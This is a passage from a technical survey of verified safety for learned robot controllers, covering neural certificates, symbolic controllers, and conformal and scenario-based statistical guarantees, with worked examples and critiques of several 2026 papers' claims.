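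Žikelić and colleagues train $V$ and the controller together, each with two layers of 128 neurons. Their verifier checks the average decrease in $V$ at grid points and covers the states in between with a Lipschitz margin, much as Sun and colleagues did for contraction. Within three hours per run, they proved success probabilities over an unlimited horizon of at least 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. The true probabilities may well be higher. The training and verification loop could not repair a poor initial controller for the pendulum.

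Failure in up to one run in ten is too much for most robots. Increasing the guaranteed probability from 90% to 99.9% raises the required value of $V$ on unsafe states from 10 to 1,000. This makes the function steeper, so the network needs a finer grid. If the network represents the logarithm of $V$ instead, the required value rises only from 2.3 to 6.9. Badings and colleagues have developed logarithmic certificates, which *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites alongside certificates for more complex temporal requirements.

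Other 2026 papers drop the assumption of discrete time steps or a fixed $V$. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for continuous-time systems with random noise. Its guarantee has the same form, with a success probability of at least $1 - 1/\beta$ if $V$ is at least $\beta$ on unsafe states. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change with time. A controller that follows a timed reference would also need a time-varying certificate.

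### Symbolic controllers

A symbolic controller replaces the search for $V$ with a table. The program divides the states into cells and the control inputs into a finite list. For every cell and input, it computes all cells the robot could be in one step later, under any allowed disturbance. It then works backwards from the goal. With $W_H$ as the set of goal cells, it computes

$$W_i = W_H \,\cup\, \{\text{safe cells from which some input leads only to cells in } W_{i+1}\}$$

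The collected cells form the winning set. For each one, the table contains an input that keeps the robot safe and brings it at least one step closer to the goal, whatever the disturbance.

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, so dividing the range of each into 16 intervals would give about $7 \times 10^{16}$ cells. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) therefore models only the position and velocity of the arm's hand, which leaves six state variables in three dimensions or four in a plane. A torque controller cancels the arm's dynamics, so the hand behaves, up to a bounded error, like a point whose acceleration the program can choose.

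They do not report how many cells they used, but an estimate with invented resolutions gives an idea of the scale. With 50 position cells and 16 velocity cells per axis, a planar grid has 640,000 cells and a spatial one has 512 million. If each axis also has nine possible accelerations, the spatial table covers about $3.7 \times 10^{11}$ combinations of cell and input. Using the finished table takes 0.05 milliseconds per step on average. In simulation, the controller succeeded in every trial without a violation, while a conventional planner with a tracking controller succeeded in 76%.

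### A learned motion with a certified override

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this table to supervise a learned motion. Like the neural ODE planner in SaGe-MP, the motion is a velocity field fitted to demonstrations. An ordinary controller follows it. Five or ten times per second, the supervisor computes where the controller's next acceleration could take the hand, allowing for disturbances. If every cell the hand could reach lies in the winning set, the robot applies that acceleration. Otherwise, the supervisor substitutes a certified acceleration from the table, preferring those that stay close to the learned motion.

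The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- The computed transitions include everything the modelled hand can do.
- The grid versions of the safe and goal sets contain no state outside the real sets. (The paper calls them over-approximations, which would be the wrong direction. Narendra and colleagues have it right.)
- The acceleration the arm delivers differs from the requested one by no more than the disturbance bound.
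- The obstacle map is correct.
- The safety margin covers the hand and its tool.

The elbow and the rest of the arm are outside the proof, as are the joint limits.

Kumar and colleagues ran 300 simulated trials with handwriting motions, nearly all with obstacles, pushes or both. The supervised robot completed 95.67% of them and never collided. A filter based on Lyapunov and barrier functions completed 65.67% and collided in 18%. The supervised robot also followed the learned motion more closely, but it moved less smoothly, probably because the table contains only a limited set of accelerations. Twelve of its 13 failures occurred with motions learned by a neural network. Most failures were timeouts or joint-limit violations.

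The timeouts point to a gap in the proof that the robot reaches the goal. A cell belongs to the winning set if the robot *can* reach the goal from it, so a learned motion that circles forever inside the set passes the supervisor's test every time. The test therefore proves that the robot stays safe and can still reach the goal, but not that it will reach it. One repair would be to store the number of steps from each cell to the goal and override the learned motion whenever the number for the robot's current cell has not fallen for some fixed time.

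For moving obstacles, a server recomputes the winning set while the robot moves. It reuses the grid and its transitions, which saves much of the work. On a physical Franka arm, the program requested an update every 400 milliseconds, and the hand avoided a moving virtual obstacle and stopped within 10 millimetres of its target. An obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s covers 20 centimetres between such updates, so the safety margin or a prediction must account for this movement. If the server finds no winning set, the supervisor may apply the uncertified acceleration, whereas Narendra and colleagues hold the arm in place.

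### When the reference or the obstacles change

| Change | SaGe-MP's reachable sets | Certificate function | Winning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reference | Recompute, 52 s to 36 min | Verify again, probably retrain | Still valid |
| Moved obstacle | Compare again, about 0.1 s | Still valid if the obstacle misses the level set | Recompute |
| New goal | New reference in most cases | Retrain | Recompute |

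A new reference changes where the tracking controller sends the robot from each state, so a function that decreased at every step under the old reference may increase under the new one. An ordinary certificate is therefore poorly suited to a generative planner. If the certificate takes hours to train, as in the spacecraft tests, the planner would have produced another reference long before training finished. FaSTrack and contraction methods avoid this problem because their functions depend jointly on the robot's state and the reference.

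A certificate can still guarantee safety after the obstacles change. A robot that starts at $x_1$ stays in the set where $V(x) \le V(x_1)$ until it reaches the goal, so a new obstacle outside that set cannot affect it. In the doorway example, an obstacle 0.35 metres from the line endangers a robot that starts 0.4 metres from the line, but not one that starts 0.3 metres from it.

The winning set suits a planner that replans often, because it does not depend on the reference. Any proposal can serve as a suggestion, even an infeasible one. But this works only when the model has few state variables, which rules out SaGe-MP's 12-state quadcopter.

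A certificate could still extend a SaGe-MP proof beyond step $K$, when the target stays fixed and the feedback loop no longer changes with time. For a quadcopter that should hover at the end of its reference, an engineer could verify one level set around the hovering state, small enough to fit inside the goal. If the last reachable set lies inside this level set, the quadcopter stays at the goal indefinitely. The level set could shift with the plan, so one proof would cover every plan that ends in a hover.

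## Model error, perception and statistical guarantees

All the proofs so far concern equations. The limit of 0.1 metres for a doorway robot that starts on its line, for example, assumes that each correction halves the offset and that no disturbance exceeds 0.05 metres per step. A real robot can stray further, or have less room, if its wheels, sensors, map or timing differ from what the proof assumes:

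| Assumption | Example of a violation | Largest possible offset |
|---|---|---|
| None violated | | 0.10 m |
| Correct dynamics | The wheels deliver 80% of each correction | 0.125 m |
| True disturbance bound | Pushes reach 0.08 m per step | 0.16 m |
| Known state | The position estimate is wrong by up to 0.04 m | 0.14 m |
| Punctual control | Each correction uses the previous step's offset | 0.17 m |
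| Known obstacles | The door frame is 0.05 m closer than on the map | 0.10 m, but with 0.05 m less clearance |

With a delay of three steps, the corrections arrive so late that they amplify the error, and the offset can grow without limit.

An engineer can include most of these effects in the model by treating sensor error as another bounded input to the computation graph and delay as extra state variables that store old measurements. SaGe-MP's proofs account for disturbances but assume the controller receives the exact state without delay. Adding the other effects would widen the reachable sets, and each would need a justified bound.

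### A learned model of the robot

Suppose a network $\hat f$ replaces the equations of motion $f$. A proof about $\hat f$ transfers to the robot if the model error is at most $\epsilon$ throughout some region $D$ of states and inputs:

$$\|f(x,u)-\hat f(x,u)\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } (x,u)\in D$$

The engineer adds $\epsilon$ to the disturbance bound, computes the reachable sets, and checks that these sets and the controller's inputs stay inside $D$. The robot starts in $D$, where the bound holds, so its next state lies in the next computed set. That set is also in $D$, so the same argument applies to each later step. If a set extends outside $D$, the proof stops at that step, even if no obstacle is near.

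A low average error on test data does not give $\epsilon$. A quadcopter model could be accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong near the ground, where air from the rotors rebounds. The test data may include few points in that region, but the quadcopter would pass through it when landing. Planning can make this worse because, as *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) points out, a planner may exploit a model's inaccuracies, for example by choosing a shortcut that exists only in the model.

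The Lipschitz argument that Sun and colleagues used for contraction can turn sampled errors into a bound that holds over all of $D$. It adds a margin $Lr$ to the largest sampled error, where $L$ limits how fast the error changes and $r$ is the largest distance from any point of $D$ to its nearest sample. With a largest sampled error of 0.01, $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, the bound is 0.06. For a planar quadcopter, $D$ has eight dimensions (six state variables and two inputs), so halving $r$ takes about $2^8 = 256$ times as many samples. $L$ also depends on the real robot's unknown dynamics, so its value has to be assumed.

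For SaGe-MP's learned planar quadcopter, the listed disturbance bound of 0.01 would have to cover the model's error as well as any wind. That bound applies only to the velocities and spin rate, so it leaves no allowance for errors in the predicted position or tilt.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability, without assuming a particular shape for their distribution. Take $n$ errors that played no part in training, sort them from smallest to largest, and let $q$ be the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. A new error then satisfies

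$$\Pr[s_{\text{new}} \le q] \ge 1-\delta$$

The argument requires only that the $n+1$ errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list, so it exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\delta$. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive errors within a single run usually are not, because one slippery patch can affect several in a row.

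Suppose an engineer makes 199 separate test drives and records the prediction error at the same point in each. For 95% coverage, $q$ is the 190th smallest error, say 0.03 metres. The next drive's error at that point is at most 0.03 metres with probability at least 95%.

A ten-step plan needs all ten error bounds to hold at once. One way to ensure this is to divide the permitted 5% failure probability equally among the steps, so each bound may fail with probability 0.5%. The rank then rises to 199, and $q$ becomes the largest of the 199 recorded errors. With 100 steps, each bound may fail with probability 0.05%, and the rank rises to 200. Since there is no 200th error, the bound is infinite. A finite bound would require at least 1,999 recorded errors.

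Scoring whole drives avoids this. If the score is the largest error in a complete 100-step drive, the same 199 drives give a 95% bound for all 100 steps at once. This requires the drives to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them.

The 95% is an average over the recorded data as well as the new drive. An unlucky set of recordings gives a bound that is too low, and it stays too low for every later drive. Scenario methods, which also work from random samples, usually state these two risks separately. If $k$ of $N$ independent test runs fail, they certify a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ when

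$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\,\varepsilon^j (1-\varepsilon)^{N-j} \le \beta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were $\varepsilon$. With no failures, it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

### A thousand runs of Dubins' car

Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction to support a 99.9% claim for their neural tracking controller. The controller drives a Dubins' car, which has two position coordinates and a heading, by setting its speed and turning rate every 0.05 seconds. They applied conformal prediction to 1,000 simulated runs for each of three references that the controller tracked. A run's score was the total distance by which it left a chain of obstacle-free boxes around the reference or missed the target, so a score of zero means the run satisfied the reach-avoid property at every time step.

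All the scores were zero. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the rank is 1,000, so $q$ is zero too. Xu and colleagues conclude that any future run will satisfy the property "at 99.9% confidence".

The conformal theorem supports a weaker statement. Its 99.9% probability applies to the whole procedure, including the cases where a test run fails and $q$ is above zero. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs, twice the rate the claim suggests, has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure and receiving the same certificate.

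For each reference, the data show a failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. The three references had 3,000 such runs in total, so the data show that the average failure rate across the three is below 0.1%, but not that each rate is.

All these figures apply to starting states drawn uniformly from the computed starting set and disturbances drawn independently at each step. The test disturbances were up to three times the stated bound, which makes the result more impressive. But independent disturbances mostly cancel out, unlike a steady crosswind. A one-second gust could push left at more than half strength for 20 steps in a row, which has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening with independent disturbances.

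### Model error outside the training data

A robot that moves away from its training data breaks exchangeability, because the new errors no longer resemble the recorded ones. Earlier planners dealt with this by keeping the robot inside a trusted region near the data. Srinivasan and colleagues let it leave temporarily and use weighted conformal prediction, in which nearby recordings count for more. A recording at distance $d_i$ from the planned state and input gets weight $\rho^{d_i}$, with $\rho$ at most 1. The program divides all weights by $1+\sum_i \rho^{d_i}$ and places the remaining share,

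$$\tilde w_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_i \rho^{d_i}}$$

on an infinite error. The bound $q$ is the level below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight lies.

Take $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha = 5\%$ and 100 recordings. If they are all at distance 1, their raw weights sum to 50 and the infinite error gets about 2%, so the bound is finite. At distance 5, the sum is only 3.1 and the infinite error gets 24%. The bound is then infinite, which correctly signals that the recordings are too far away to be informative. Raising $\rho$ towards 1 keeps the bound finite at longer distances, at a price that appears in the guarantee:

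$$\Pr[\text{error} \le q] \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\, D_i$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight of recording $i$, and $D_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when the new error and recording $i$ are swapped. It is 0 if they are exchangeable and at most 1. If the recordings have a total weight of 0.9 and every $D_i$ is 0.05, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 90.5%. Nobody knows $D_i$ for a place the robot has never visited, so the size of the coverage loss cannot be calculated there without a further assumption about how fast the model error changes.

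The planner feeds these bounds into system level synthesis, a method that optimises the route and the feedback together. It represents the state as

$$x_k = z_k + \sum_{j<k} \Phi_{k,j}\,\xi_j$$

where $z_k$ is the planned state and each $\xi_j$ is an unknown vector of length at most 1. The matrices $\Phi_{k,j}$ describe how an error at step $j$ affects the robot at step $k$ after feedback. A larger error bound enlarges these matrices and widens the tube around the route, so the robot keeps further from obstacles where its model is poor. The planner can also steer towards regions where the bound is small.

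On a simulated four-state car and a 12-state quadcopter, the method improved safety over planners that used a fixed error bound or no bound, especially away from the training data. The theorem for a whole plan subtracts a further amount for the width of the tube, then adds up the losses over all steps. It also assumes that the states the robot visits are independent of the recorded errors. This assumption is hard to justify because the planner uses bounds computed from those errors to choose where to go, so it will favour places where the bound happens to be too low.

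### Control from camera images

If the doorway robot estimates its offset with a camera, an estimation error of up to 0.04 metres raises its largest offset from 0.1 to 0.14 metres. This error bound depends on the lighting, the background and the network that processes the image, so it cannot be derived from the equations of motion.

A semi-probabilistic guarantee combines a statistical bound on the camera error with a proof about the rest of the system. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs and finds that the camera error never exceeds 0.04 metres. By the conformal argument, the error in the next run stays within that limit throughout with probability at least 99%. Reachability analysis then proves that the robot stays within 0.14 metres of its line under any sequence of camera errors up to 0.04 and disturbances up to 0.05, so the robot stays within that distance with probability at least 99%.

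The recordings have to come from the same conditions as the later runs. If the engineer made them in the morning and the sun shines into the lens every evening, the evening failure rate could be 100%. The robot should also steer by the camera during the recorded runs, because with an accurate external tracking system it would drift to different places and record different images. The proofs of Geng and colleagues for a camera-controlled cart apply to a learned model of the camera, so they need a similar step.

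*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses images instead of position estimates. One network compresses each image into a short vector, and another predicts how this vector and its recent changes will evolve under a given action. The planner, again based on system level synthesis, works in the space of these vectors. Conformal prediction bounds the prediction error, with the permitted failure probability divided among the steps of the plan. The planner must also keep its tube inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration data.

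Obstacles have no coordinates in this space, so a third network, trained on simulator-labelled images, scores each vector as safe or unsafe. The program sets the threshold by scoring unsafe images kept out of training and picking a level that only a small chosen fraction of them exceed.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on simulated and physical tasks, including moving a rope, and report better safety and goal-reaching than earlier methods. They state that the guarantee assumes the errors in operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and they collect randomised runs to make this more plausible. Staying inside the ellipsoid helps, but the robot can still visit states in different proportions than it did during calibration. The safety score's threshold is also a weakness, because it is right for unsafe images drawn at random, whereas an optimiser selects plans that score well,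 which may include the rare unsafe images that the network misclassifies as safe.

### Certified starting sets from samples

Statistical methods can also certify a set of starting states. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, apply this approach to a wheeled robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The planner keeps the robot in places from which it can reach one of several known safe regions within eight seconds if something goes wrong, such as a sensor failure.

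Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves a differential equation for a value function $V$, which is negative wherever the robot can escape under any disturbance. The equation has to be solved again whenever a new obstacle appears. A neural network trained on 250 solved maps avoids this by predicting the whole function from the obstacle map. Since the prediction can be wrong, the program certifies only a smaller set, where the predicted value is at most some $\delta \le 0$.

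To test a candidate set, the program draws random starting states from it and simulates one escape from each without disturbance. For a robot with top speed $v_{\max}$, position disturbance up to $\bar d$ and turning disturbance up to $\bar d_\theta$, the position at time $t$ can differ from the simulation by at most

$$r(t) = \bar d\,t + \tfrac12\, v_{\max}\,\bar d_\theta\, t^2$$

With the test values, this is about 0.55 metres after eight seconds. An escape counts as successful only if it clears every obstacle by $r(t)$ and gets at least $r(t)$ inside the safe region. Each simulation therefore covers all disturbance sequences, including the steady crosswind that random disturbances would miss, and statistics are needed only to account for the starting state.

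The program tests 30 values of $\delta$ and keeps the largest set that passes. Any of these tests could give a misleading result, so the program divides $\beta$ by 30. If no set passes, it uses a smaller one certified in advance over many random maps, with a failure probability of at most 0.5%.

In 4,000 simulated runs from that fallback set, on maps with 3 to 11 obstacles, the robot never collided and twice arrived late. At the 99.9999% confidence level Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use, two failures in 4,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.48% on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the bound would be about 0.16%. In navigation tests, updating the sets took about 0.74 seconds per new obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for an exact solver. The gain is modest because exact methods can still handle the robot's three state variables.

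The method turns the assumption that obstacles are known into a sensor requirement. A robot that may drive for eight seconds at up to 1 m/s, plus disturbance, must detect every obstacle within 8.23 metres before it starts its escape. The guarantee does not cover obstacles that the sensor misses or that move.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, apply sampling to a simulated race between two drones with 12 state variables in total. One drone has to overtake the other safely before a gate. The program simulates random pairs of nearby starting states and records how far apart each pair drifts under the same control inputs. It certifies a state if the simulated run from there meets every requirement by more than the largest recorded drift. The number of samples follows from

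$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta + d\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities fitted to the data. For a risk of 10%, a confidence of 99.9% and $d=1$, they use 158 samples.

That number covers the drift at one chosen time step, but the certificate relies on the bounds at every step. For the 30-step runs in the tests, $d$ should be about 30, which raises the requirement to about 740 samples. The existing calculation takes less than a second, so using more samples would be an easy fix.

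When the drone is outside the certified set, the program tries to extend the set. It draws 158 starting states from a ball around the nearest boundary point, shrinks the ball to exclude any that fail, and repeats with fresh samples until a whole batch succeeds. Smith and colleagues leave the effect of this repetition to future work, but it is easy to bound. A ball with a failure rate above 10% passes one round with probability below $0.9^{158}$, or about $6\times10^{-8}$, so the chance of accepting such a ball within 100 rounds is at most about six in a million.

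The full method won more of its 500 simulated races than the alternatives. But its control calculation took 126 milliseconds on average, and the drone has to act every 100 milliseconds, so a real drone would often act late. A fallback planner took control in 38% of the steps, and it has no certificate outside the certified sets.

Smith and colleagues also note that their percentages apply to the sampling distribution, not to the states the drone visits in a race. The same is true of the wheeled robot's escape sets. If a set has a 0.5% failure rate, all the failing states could lie along its edge, where a planner that searches for short routes is likely to send the robot.

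### Tubes from recorded trajectories

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) learn a tube that works for any reference, provided the robot's dynamics are linear or can be made linear by feedback. The tracking error $e_k$ then follows the same equation, $e_{k+1} = A\,e_k + G\,w_k$, on every route, so one set of recordings can be used for every plan.

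The recordings give an estimate of the error's probability distribution at each step. Because the sample is limited, the program accounts for every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the estimate. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the distance is at most 0.001 metres, and every recorded error, added to the planned position, gives a point at least 0.1 metres from any obstacle. Moving 1% of the probability into an obstacle then uses up at least the full 0.001 metres, so the collision probability is at most 1%. The planner does this calculation for obstacles of any shape by moving the nearest recorded points first.

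Feedback makes the error distribution settle, so recordings from 20 time steps are enough to cover all later steps. The overall confidence therefore stays at 99.9% as the plan gets longer.

For a four-state system and a passage 0.3 units wide, two earlier methods found no safe plan in 100 attempts, while the new method found one every time, in 24 seconds on average. In open spaces, the earlier methods succeeded just as often and took about a hundredth of a second in some cases. The new method also planned for an eight-state drone in 4 to 10 seconds, and all the simulated flights succeeded.

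The limit on collision probability, apparently 1% for the four-state system, applies to each step separately, so over 100 steps it would permit a total risk of up to 100%. In simulation, 99% to 100% of runs were safe. The tests used 100 million recorded trajectories, which would take nearly 13 years to record on a physical robot at four seconds each. Simulated trajectories are quicker to record, but using them again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate. The method also requires known bounds on the disturbance, though not its distribution.

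### Bounds for a proof also come from data

A thousand test runs without a failure give the same bound on the failure rate for a car with three state variables as for a team of drones with 72, whereas proofs become much harder as systems grow. Runs on a physical robot also include the effects of its delays, sensor errors and worn tyres without anyone having to model them.

A proof covers rare combinations that sampling would miss, but only if disturbances stay within an assumed bound, which usually comes from measurements. Suppose an engineer sets the bound to the largest of 1,000 independently recorded disturbances, 0.04 metres. The next disturbance has up to a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one disturbance exceeds the bound, so that the proof no longer applies, can reach about 10%. Setting the bound to the largest disturbance across 999 whole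 runs would reduce the risk to 0.1% per run, and a safety margin or a physical limit on the wind could reduce it further.

The proof is still useful because it covers disturbances in any order, so the recordings only have to establish how large they can be. The same bound can also be used for a new reference on the same floor, as long as the robot's speed and manoeuvres do not produce larger disturbances. A guarantee based on counting clean runs would require a new set of runs for that reference.

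Comparing measured states with predicted ones could test SaGe-MP's disturbance bound on recordings, and the same comparison can run while the robot moves. If a difference falls outside $W$ by more than the sensor error, the proof no longer covers the rest of the run, and the robot can brake or switch to another fallback before it hits anything. A failure rate of 0.1% gives no such warning, because one run looks much the same whether the true rate is 0.1% or 1%.
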